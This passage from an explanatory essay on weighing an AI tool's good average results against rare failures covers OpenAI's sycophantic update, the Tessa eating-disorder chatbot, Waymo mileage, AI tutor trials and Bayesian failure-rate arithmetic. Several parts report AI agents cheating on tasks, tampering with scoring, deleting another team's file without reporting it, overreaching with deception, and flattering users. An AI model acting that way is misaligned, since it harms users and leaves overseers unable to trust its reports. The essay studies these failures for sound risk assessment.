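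The favorable numbers were not fully independent of the update's training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company concluded that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. A test of whether users like the model then favors the same fault again, because people often enjoy flattery. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but would not have revealed the problem.

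Outsiders cannot check all of OpenAI's account of its own mistake. But the account is unflattering, and it includes the fact that OpenAI's own testers had noticed something, which the company could have left out. OpenAI said it would in future treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when the quantitative results look good.

A business agent can produce the same pattern. If a company judges its customer service agent by satisfaction scores, and the agent grants refunds to people who aren't entitled to them, the scores will rise. An employee who reads a few conversations may feel uneasy long before the finance department finds the cost, but a manager who asks for statistics before listening to the employee will trust the scores.

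### A tool that has since changed

Good data can also describe a tool that no longer exists. This happened with Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered on its website. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, developed it with colleagues, and the company Cass ran it.

Tessa was one of the few chatbots to have been tested in a randomized trial. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. After three months, concerns about weight and body shape had fallen by 0.20 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, a small effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) The difference was almost the same after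 six months. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group. The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and posted screenshots of its replies. The chatbot had advised her to count calories, eat fewer than she burned and weigh herself regularly. Such advice can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took Tessa down within a day or so. The charity's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen such replies before.

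The trial had tested a different, rule-based chatbot, which chose its replies from text that the researchers had written in advance. In a separate study, the research team reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that this chatbot often responded badly when a user wrote something unexpected. The team could then rewrite the reply, and because the chatbot was rule-based, it could not compose diet advice that nobody had written for it.

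In 2022, Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which composes new text for each reply. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson told NPR that nobody had informed NEDA and that it would not have approved the change. Either way, the chatbot kept its name, its place on the website and its reputation as a tool that had passed a trial, but the trial was no longer relevant because the chatbot could now write replies that had not been tested.

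The trial data therefore could not support the new version when NEDA had to decide. The screenshots give no reason to doubt the trial. NEDA could have returned to the scripted version, which the evidence still supported.

The trial also did not compare Tessa with a human helpline. It compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so it showed that Tessa was better than no help. NEDA was about to close its telephone and online helpline, where staff and volunteers answered people directly. The charity denied that Tessa was a replacement, but many people who would have contacted the helpline might have turned to the chatbot anyway, and for them the relevant comparison was with a person.

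Few systems change as sharply as Tessa did. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, though recent versions count for more because its mileage has grown so quickly. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to software and vehicles make it hard to draw definite conclusions from miles that older versions drove. Waymo addresses this kind of objection in its published methodology, arguing that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. It adds that safety researchers commonly pool different makers' versions of a feature such as automatic braking.

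Pooling miles across software versions works well for estimating what the whole program has done for road safety so far, and a reduction as large as 82% is unlikely to vanish with one update. But pooling can hide a fault that one version introduced or failed to remove. The miles relevant to the DMV were those driven on freeways since the June update, a small fraction of the 271.3 million.

The same applies to the records example. Suppose the developer replaced the agent's underlying model after 60,000 of the year's 100,000 tasks, and the deletion happened afterwards. The new version has brought in 40,000 × $4 = $160,000 and lost $150,000, a net gain of $10,000, compared with $250,000 for the whole year. It may be no more dangerous than the old version, since a single deletion could have happened in either period by chance. But the company can take reassurance from the first 60,000 tasks only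 if it has reason to think the two versions handle deletions alike.

Many companies wouldn't know when their AI system had changed. A developer can update a model that runs on its own servers without the customer installing anything. The customer's staff may also rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to another database. Any of these changes can make last quarter's usefulness figures out of date.

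### People for whom the average does not hold

An average can be accurate and up to date but still describe few of the people it covers. Trials of AI tutors in 2026 produced opposite results in different places.

In June, Google DeepMind published *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Students there used the company's Gemini tutor in teacher-led sessions for eight weeks, and their mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than they would typically gain in a year. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. In October, Liu and colleagues published *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, which reported on a trial across 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student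 from the middle to about the 36th percentile.

The trials differed in the students' age, the setting, the teacher's role and the measure of success, so they cannot show which difference mattered. Perhaps the teachers in Sierra Leone kept students working on the problems, while some university students let the tutor do the work for them. Whatever the explanation, combining the two results would be misleading. If the trials were the same size, the average effect would be (0.26 − 0.37) ÷ 2, or about −0.06 standard deviations. A reader would conclude that AI tutors make almost no difference, even though they made a difference in both places.

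The Sierra Leone average also doesn't show that the stronger students gained most. If a school bought the tutor to help students who had fallen behind, its average could rise while the gap between its students widened.

Averages can also hide the difference between having access to a tool and using it. In a third trial, in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Philip Oreopoulos and Chloe Low found that the learning platform Khan Academy produced small gains with an AI tutor and similar gains without one. Students seldom used the tutor, so the average across everyone with access is little evidence of whether it helps or harms students who use it often.

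Tessa's trial had a similar limit. It enrolled women who were at high risk but did not yet have a clinical eating disorder, whereas anyone could open the chatbot on NEDA's website. Even if Cass had changed nothing, the trial would have provided little evidence about how Tessa would affect people who were already ill.

The variation in Waymo's results is less worrying. Injury crashes fell by 65% in Los Angeles and by 90% in San Francisco, and the company reports large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as overall. But it has no separate figure for road workers. When a car enters a closed lane, the workers bear much of the danger while the passengers get a faster trip. An average over all road users cannot show whether the workers find that acceptable.

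A company can have such a group among its own customers. Suppose the agent in the records example gains $5 on each of 90,000 tasks but loses $5 on each of the other 10,000, because it confuses customers who have two surnames. The average is still $4:

(90,000 × $5 − 10,000 × $5) ÷ 100,000 = $4

If the company gave those 10,000 tasks back to its staff, its annual gain before any deletion would rise from $400,000 to $450,000, and it would stop treating a tenth of its customers badly. The company can't see this option from the average alone, and those customers may never complain because they may see each error as an isolated nuisance.

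### Questions to ask of a favorable average

Before a manager answers a report of a failure with "but it works well overall", the company should be able to answer these questions:

- **How many of the uses behind the average were of the kind that failed?** For freeway driving, Waymo had too few miles to make a comparison. If the answer is none, the average has no bearing on how often the failure will happen.
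- **Would the failure have changed the average?** A car can enter a closed lane every day without raising its crash rate. If the measure cannot register the failure, its good results are no defense.
- **What has changed since someone collected the data?** The model is only one possibility. A new instruction, a wider permission or a different connected system can matter just as much.
- **Did the people who suffered the harm appear in the data, and how did the tool do for them?** A figure for all users answers this only if the tool affects them all in much the same way.
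- **What was the tool compared with?** Being better than a waiting list does not make a chatbot better than a helpline.
- **Did anyone who used the tool closely object, and what happened to the objection?** OpenAI's testers could not say exactly what was wrong, but they were looking at something that the metrics did not cover.

A company will rarely have complete data on a tool's usefulness, and missing data are not evidence that the tool is harmful. If they were, no organization could extend a tool to a new use, because no data on that use exist beforehand. Better records would fill some of these gaps in time. Until then, a company should give the average full weight for the uses, versions and people it covers, and much less weight elsewhere.

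In the records example, a change of model would shrink the relevant data further. If the developer replaced the model 60% of the way through the year, and the 1,000 tasks in which the agent could delete anything were spread evenly, only about 400 of them used the current version. The company would then have one deletion in about 400 comparable tasks.

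## How much should one failure change the estimated failure rate?

Before the deletion, the agent in the records example had never destroyed anything, so its observed failure rate was zero. Afterwards, the observed rate is one deletion per 100,000 tasks. Zero was a poor estimate of the true rate, and a single event isn't enough to estimate it precisely. How far the company should change its estimate depends mostly on what it had good reason to believe beforehand.

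### What a clean year would have shown

Suppose the agent had finished all 100,000 tasks without a deletion. If each task has the same small chance p of a deletion, and the tasks are independent of each other, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

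(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

After 100,000 tasks with no deletions, the upper bound on the deletion rate is 3 per 100,000, slightly above the break-even rate of 2.7. So even a year with no deletions would not have been enough to rule out a long-run loss from the agent by the usual standard. The company would have needed about 112,000 tasks with no deletions to do that.

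*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend such an operation as the method of choice based on a single study.

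### Adding the deletion

When events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count. If the true average is λ deletions per 100,000 tasks, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ), and the chance of a year with exactly one is λ × e^(−λ). The upper bound after one deletion is the rate at which a year with one deletion or none would occur only 5% of the time:

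e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 4.7

The deletion raises the one-sided upper bound from 3.0 to 4.7 per 100,000. A two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, runs from 0.03 to 5.6. In an average year, the company would gain about $396,000 at the low end and lose about $436,000 at the high end. To bring the one-sided upper bound below the break-even point, the company would need about 78,000 more tasks without another deletion, for a total of about 178,000. That would take a little over nine months.

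### Updating an estimate step by step

A confidence interval doesn't give the probability that the tool loses money. To calculate that, the company needs a prior, which describes how plausible it considered each possible failure rate before the year began. A gamma distribution is a convenient prior because updating it takes only addition.

1. Measure use in units of 100,000 tasks, and let λ be the true average number of deletions per unit.
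2. Give each value of λ a prior weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Roughly speaking, the prior counts for as much as having already seen a deletions in b units of use.
3. Multiply this by the Poisson probability of what happened. For k deletions in t units, that is proportional to λ^k × e^(−tλ).
4. The product is proportional to λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b.
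5. The average of the new distribution, (a + k) ÷ (b + t), is the updated estimate of the rate.

A company with no earlier evidence might use a flat prior (a = 1, b = 0), which treats all rates as equally plausible, or the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0), which gives more weight to low rates. After a year with one deletion, the estimate under the flat prior is (1 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) = 2 deletions per 100,000 tasks. The chance that the true rate is above the break-even point is then e^(−2.67) × (1 + 2.67), or about 25%.

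| | After a clean year | After one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Upper 95% bound, per 100,000 tasks | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Jeffreys prior: estimated rate | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Jeffreys prior: chance that the tool loses money | 2% | 15% |
| Jeffreys prior: expected gain per year | $325,000 | $175,000 |
| Flat prior: estimated rate | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Flat prior: chance that the tool loses money | 7% | 25% |
| Flat prior: expected gain per year | $250,000 | $100,000 |

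The chances in the table refer to the long run, but the company could also be unlucky in any one year. Three or more deletions in the next 100,000 tasks would wipe out that year's gain, and the chance of that is about 22% under the Jeffreys prior and 31% under the flat one.

Under both priors the agent remains worth using on average, if $150,000 is a fair estimate of what a deletion costs. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn against using an upper bound as a deliberately pessimistic estimate, and recommend a candid one based on everything known about the rate. A cautious manager who used the upper bound of 4.7 deletions in the profit calculation would find an annual loss of about $305,000, but would also have rejected the agent after a perfect year, when the upper bound would have been three deletions, costing $450,000.

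Winkler and colleagues also point out that when events are very rare, priors meant to express no opinion, such as the two in the table, give quite different answers. In their main example, a dye used by radiologists causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's risk, which is 12 times the old dye's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the belief that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, and almost certainly less than five times as risky. After taking the 167 patients into account, they estimate the new dye's risk at 0.022%.

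That estimate looks too low. A group of 167 patients given the old dye would have had no reactions 78% of the time, so the clean record gives little reason to think the new dye is seven times safer. The estimate is low because the prior, equivalent to only 0.042 reactions in 28 patients, puts most of its weight on rates close to zero. A single reaction among the 167 would have raised the estimate to (0.042 + 1) ÷ (28 + 167), or 0.53%, about 25 times as high. A company that uses an informed prior should check in advance how much one failure would change its estimate.

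Suppose the agent's developer reports two deletions in a million tasks at other customers, or 0.2 per 100,000. The company isn't sure that those customers use the agent as it does, so it gives the report only as much weight as data from 100,000 tasks (a = 0.2, b = 1). A year without a deletion would have lowered its estimate to 0.1. After the deletion, the estimate is (0.2 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.6, six times what it would have been without one, but the chance that the tool loses money is still below 1%.

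### When one event should change minds sharply

A failure is strong evidence for one explanation over another when it is much more likely under the first. The likelihood ratio is the failure's probability under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the earlier odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the company's engineers had argued that the agent could not reach the delete command, and the managers were 99% sure the argument was sound. If it was sound, they put the chance of a deletion during the year at one in 1,000. If it was unsound, they expected about three deletions a year, which makes the chance of exactly one 3 × e^(−3), or 15%. One deletion is therefore about 150 times as likely if the argument is unsound. After one deletion, the odds that the argument is unsound rise from 1:99 to about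 150:99, and the probability rises from 1% to 60%.

The less likely the engineers said a deletion was, the more one deletion should reduce confidence in their argument. If they had put the chance of a deletion at one in 100 assuming the argument was sound, the probability that they were wrong would rise to only 13%. If they had put it at one in 10,000, that probability would rise to 94%.

Another company might have predicted one deletion a year, with a 10% chance that the true figure was three. One deletion in a year has a probability of 37% at the predicted rate and 15% at the higher one, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to about 4%. The deletion may be just as expensive and upsetting as at the first company, but the managers should be slightly more confident in their forecast than they were at the start of the year. If the deletion had come after only 10,000 tasks, however,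 the probability of the higher rate would have risen to about 21%.

Nobody should put the chance of a failure at exactly zero, because even a tiny chance can change the conclusion. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) analyzed a blood test for rare metabolic disorders in newborns. About 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative when Smith's daughter, Casey, became the first to test positive. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for. Casey certainly had it if the test never gives false positives, but the probability was only 4.9% if the test gives a false positive once in 13,000 times. The 13,000 earlier results did little to show which of those two rates was right.

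A company faces the same problem when an automatic monitor that has never raised a false alarm reports that the agent deleted records. If real deletions are rarer than false alarms, the report is probably wrong, despite the monitor's history. The company should check whether the records are gone before updating its estimated failure rate.

### Failures that reach the news

All these calculations assume that the company counted its tasks whether or not something went wrong, but news reports tend to cover only the firms where something did. Suppose 1,000 firms each give the same agent 100,000 tasks in a year, and only one firm has a deletion, which the press reports. The rate calculated from that firm alone is one deletion per 100,000 tasks. Across all the firms, it is one per 100 million, which is 1,000 times lower. The upper bound for the whole group is 4.7 per 100 million, far below the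 break-even point.

The firm in the news should also use the group's figure if it set up its agent the same way the others did, because then it differs from them only in its bad luck. If it gave its agent much wider permissions, the other 999 firms' results are weak evidence about its own risk.

The group's figure also assumes that the other 999 firms had no deletions, but they may have had some and not disclosed them. If only one deletion in 100 becomes public, the single report implies about 100 deletions, or 0.1 per 100,000 tasks. The rate would reach the break-even point only if fewer than one deletion in about 2,700 became public. That much underreporting seems unlikely for losses of $150,000, but it is much more plausible for smaller errors that firms can quietly repair.

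More failure reports help a company learn what can go wrong, but not how often it does. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. A language model labeled 17.2% of them as destructive actions, but that is a share of complaints rather than of all tasks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the independent AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

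Drug companies face the same difficulty when a side effect turns up only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises them not to estimate its frequency from the reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. They should instead apply the rule of three to the patients they studied, none of whom had the side effect. This can overstate the risk, since 3/n is an upper bound, but the company knows n, the number of patients it studied.

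Selection also happens inside companies. An organization with 40 AI tools, each with a 5% chance of a serious incident in a given year, has an 87% chance of at least one incident that year. Its executives will then review the tool that failed as if they had picked it out beforehand. They should expect such a review in most years, even if all 40 tools perform exactly as predicted.

### Which uses belong in the comparison

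The company's answer also depends on which tasks it counts. Over all 100,000 tasks, the deletion leaves a 15% to 25% chance that the agent loses money. But if the agent could delete something in only 1,000 of those tasks, that group earned $4,000 and breaks even at 0.027 deletions per 1,000 tasks. With one deletion in the group, the chance that it loses money in the long run is more than 99% under either prior. So the agent as a whole is probably worth keeping, but letting it delete things almost certainly isn't worthwhile unless the way it does so changes.

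A company that has just started using an agent has to borrow a failure rate from elsewhere, and which one it chooses can matter more than any of the statistics. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published the rates at which 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

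Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines a model's cheating rate as the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The right-hand column below shows the chance that a company would see cheating at least once in ten similar tasks, if the tasks were independent.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of at least one case in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
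| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 78% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated once in its first ten tasks, that would be surprising, and a reason to look for something unusual in the company's setup. The same result from Gemini 3.8 Flash would be ordinary, though the company might well reconsider its choice of model. An average for "AI agents" would be misleading in both cases. The developer's name isn't a precise guide either, because the rates for Google's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

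Even the right model's average rate may not fit the company's work. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a company whose tasks resembled that one scenario should expect 20%. The tests are also imprecise, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

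The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the lowest rate among the five models was 7.8%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI counted it as cheating to search the internet for ready-made solutions or to attack systems outside the task. An office agent that updates addresses has little opportunity to do either, so these rates are a poor forecast of how often it will misbehave.

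A narrower comparison group matches the company's own use better but contains fewer runs, which widens the interval around the estimated failure rate. The company can choose the narrowest group that still contains enough runs to be informative, and it should do so before it sees which group makes the agent look better. Otherwise, people can pick a group that makes the failure look normal or shocking, depending on whether they want to keep the agent or withdraw it.

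### How much testing can show about very rare failures

At 100,000 tasks a year, the company can learn within a year or two whether deletions at $150,000 each outweigh the agent's benefits, but it can't learn this as quickly for much more expensive failures. If one error could cost $150 million, the break-even rate would be 1,000 times lower. The company would then need about 112 million tasks without such an error, or more than 1,100 years of work, to show that the agent's error rate was below that.

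Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described this limit in their 1993 paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Designers of flight-control software were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone whose only evidence is a period of failure-free operation should put the chance of another equally long failure-free period at only about 50%. The flat prior gives exactly this result, and after a year with one deletion, it gives the company in the records example only a 25% chance that the next year will be clean.

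Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's cars have now driven nearly that far, but the calculation assumes that the system never changes, and Waymo's cars have used many versions of the software.

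Strigini and colleagues have since looked for ways to use other evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that earlier calculations ignored everything engineers knew before the cars reached the road. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only a few beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below a certain level. The calculation then uses the prior that is least favorable to the system among those consistent with these beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, conclude that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims, especially when a system's design gives strong reasons to expect safety.

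The same method applies to the records example. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the true rate is between 0.01 and 0.1 deletions per 100,000 tasks, but don't say how the remaining 10% of probability is spread over other rates. The least favorable assumption is that all of it falls on rates just above the break-even point. A year without deletions would then have raised the company's confidence that the agent is profitable to at least 99%, from 90%. One deletion lowers that confidence from 90% to as little as 32%, because a deletion is so improbable at the rates the engineers believed in.

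The 32% is a lower limit, useful to a regulator or safety engineer who needs a claim that holds even if the unstated beliefs are wrong. For an ordinary business decision, the engineers should instead follow Winkler and colleagues' advice to be candid and say what they think about the remaining 10%.

Clean tasks also provide less information when they resemble each other. If the agent makes 100 almost identical address changes with the same instructions, their success is closer to one successful test than to 100, so a bound of 3/n that counts each one separately is too optimistic. Software updates also change the failure rate during the count. Zhao, Robu and colleagues therefore also modeled the trend in disengagements, the occasions when human drivers took over, during 51 months of Waymo's public road testing. Disengagements are far more common than serious crashes, so a trend in them can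 appear much sooner. The researchers recommend using such models to help plan tests, after checking how accurate the models' earlier predictions were.

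## When does the worst possible loss matter more than the average result?

The calculations so far have varied how often the agent deletes records, but have mostly left the cost at $150,000 a time. That figure also comes from a single deletion. Suppose that 19 deletions in 20 do cost $150,000, but one in 20 destroys records that nobody can rebuild and costs the company $10 million. The mean loss per deletion is then:

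0.95 × $150,000 + 0.05 × $10,000,000 = $642,500

At one deletion per 100,000 tasks, the agent brings in $400,000 a year and causes an average loss of $642,500, so the company is $242,500 a year worse off. The break-even point falls from 2.7 deletions per 100,000 tasks to about 0.6. But the first deletion has a 95% chance of being an ordinary one, in which case the company would record the same $250,000 profit as before. It has a 5% chance of costing $10 million, and a company that took that loss as typical would overestimate the mean loss about 16-fold.

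Managers would be slow to discover the first mistake from experience. If the company averages one deletion a year, it has a 61% chance of going ten years without a $10 million loss. It would gain about $2.6 million in that time, and its managers would reasonably think they had been right. One $10 million loss would cancel about 39 years of gains at that rate.

At one deletion a year, the agent loses money if more than about one in 39 deletions are this expensive, so the company only needs to know whether the true share is above or below that level. A single ordinary deletion gives little evidence either way, because it is almost equally likely whether the share is one in 20 or one in 100.

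### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large ones make up much of the total. Statisticians often describe them with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α. The tail exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

If α is 2, losses above $10 million are a hundredth as common as losses above $1 million. Each tenfold range of loss sizes adds only a tenth as much to the average as the range below it, so the average quickly approaches a finite value. If α is 0.7, losses above $10 million are a fifth as common as losses above $1 million, and each tenfold range adds twice as much as the range below it. For any α of 1 or less, the model's average loss is infinite.

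Exponents that low appear in data on real losses. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data an incident exposed, whatever the type or size of the organization. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for financial losses from cyber incidents and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. An AI agent's mistakes may be less extreme than security breaches, but nobody has a long enough record of them to rely on that.

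Real losses have a ceiling, as Chen and Wang acknowledge, but the average is still hard to estimate because it depends mainly on where that ceiling is. A company therefore has to estimate its worst possible loss before it can estimate its average loss. Suppose losses start at $10,000 and follow a power law with an exponent of 0.7. If no loss can exceed $10 million, the average is about $240,000. If the ceiling is $1 billion, the average is about $1 million. In both cases, half of the losses are below $27,000.

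Even when the true average is finite, the average of past losses is usually too low. In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) simulated samples of 1,000 losses with an exponent of 1.25, and the sample average fell below the true one about 80% of the time. In the rest, an enormous loss pushed the average far above the true one. By Taleb's formula, losses larger than any in the sample account for about 23% of the true average when the sample has 1,000 losses, and about half when it has 20. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies similar methods to deaths in war and estimates a true average almost three times the one in the historical record.

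According to Pain and Romanosky (2026), the median loss from a security incident is nearly $3 million, while the top 10% of losses in 2024 averaged more than $28 million. Those largest losses alone add about $2.8 million to the overall average, roughly as much as a median loss. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports the same median, based on incidents that became public. Small incidents often stay private, so the true median is probably lower and the gap between it and the largest losses wider.

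### Losses that later gains cannot repay

A company that loses $10 million and survives can earn the money back. Ruin, a loss that ends the organization, leaves no later gains to offset it. A good average result is therefore little comfort when ruin is possible, especially if the organization takes the same risk repeatedly.

A gambler starts with $100 and bets everything each round. The money has a 90% chance of growing by half and a 10% chance of disappearing. On average, a round multiplies the bet by 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, a gain of 35%.

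| Rounds played | Average amount held | Chance of having anything left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $135 | 90% |
| 10 | $2,011 | 35% |
| 20 | $40,427 | 12% |
| 50 | $329 million | 0.5% |

The average keeps rising because the rare gambler who survives 50 rounds has about $64 billion. About 199 of every 200 people who try to play 50 rounds end up with nothing.

The size of the stake causes the ruin. A gambler who risks only a tenth of the money each round gains 5% after a win and loses 10% after a loss. Over 50 rounds, the average split is 45 wins and 5 losses, which turns $100 into about $531, and no run of losses can reduce the money to zero.

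In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable, because someone who keeps accepting a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. If the risk is one in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and over 99% after 50,000.

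That conclusion goes too far for a company, because ruin becomes certain only if the company keeps taking the risk indefinitely and the risk doesn't shrink. An annual risk of one in a million adds up to one in 50,000 over 20 years, and most companies face a much greater danger from ordinary competition. If the annual risk is one in 20, the chance of ruin over 20 years is 64%, and the rule is good advice.

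The same loss can ruin one company and merely hurt another. Suppose each task is worth $10 more than the old method instead of $4. The agent then brings in $1 million a year, and the average net gain is $357,500 a year even with the occasional $10 million loss. A company with $100 million in reserves should keep using the agent. A company with $5 million in reserves would need nearly six years before it could absorb a $10 million loss, even if it saved everything the agent earned, and there is about a 25% chance that the loss would come first. The smaller company should not use the agent unless it can reduce the size of the possible loss.

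Some harm is irreversible even though it ruins no business. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how much it destroys. PocketOS got its database back because its host had kept copies, but no backup would have helped if the agent had published the customer records. PocketOS might have paid compensation and carried on, but no payment could restore the safety of a customer whose violent former partner had learned their new address. Companies should list such harm separately, because including it in an average as the likely compensation would undercount it.

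Waiting for information is also more valuable when the possible harm is irreversible. In the records example, suspending the agent for a month costs about $33,000 in lost savings, and the company can switch it back on afterwards. That is a small cost if engineers can use the month to establish whether the agent is able to publish customer data, but waiting gains very little if they have no way of finding out.

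### What a moderate failure reveals about a worse one

A $150,000 deletion is evidence about the risk of a $10 million one if the same process can produce both. Suppose the agent sometimes selects too many records to delete. The damage depends on how many records happen to match, so the same error could cause either loss.

With enough of these mistakes recorded, engineers can estimate how often larger ones will happen. Suppose 50 deletions removed more than 100 records, 10 removed more than 1,000, and two removed more than 10,000. Deletions were a fifth as common at each tenfold increase in size, so over the same amount of use, the company should expect about 0.4 deletions of more than 100,000 records. This extrapolation is reasonable because the recorded cases cover a wide range of sizes and the estimate goes only one tenfold increase further.

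Extrapolating from moderate deletions to extreme ones would fail if something changed between those sizes. A setting that blocks any command affecting more than 20,000 records would end the pattern there. A very large deletion might also spread to the backups and cost far more per record than the small ones did. Engineers can check for both by looking at how the system works, but not from the list of past deletions.

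The managers can't extrapolate from one deletion. If they had thought it equally likely that one deletion in 20 costs $10 million and that none do, seeing one deletion without that loss would lower the probability of the worse case only from 50% to 49%.

The extreme loss may also have a cause unrelated to the agent's own mistakes. An attacker who takes control of the agent might copy the whole database and sell it. Organizations cannot estimate how often such attacks will happen from how often the agent has selected too many records by mistake, and fixing the selection error would not prevent them.

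Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) suggests that extreme losses often have ordinary causes. It covers the 103 largest cyber losses from 2015 to 2019, which had a median of $47 million and totaled $18 billion. Most began the same way as small incidents, with stolen credentials, hidden access routes or known flaws that nobody had fixed, which supports treating moderate failures as warnings. But attackers linked to governments were behind one in five of the events, and a single campaign, the NotPetya malware of 2017, accounted for nearly a fifth of the losses. A company that extrapolated only from its own staff's mistakes would not have anticipated these attacks.

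### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

AI developers face a version of this problem before every release, because a model may answer billions of queries after passing a test with a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Their method takes more information from each test query than whether the model failed once:

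1. Choose a behavior, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas, and collect test queries that resemble real use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model shows the behavior when someone sends that query. A query that the model almost always refuses may still succeed once in 1,000 attempts.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
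4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that about one query in n will exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

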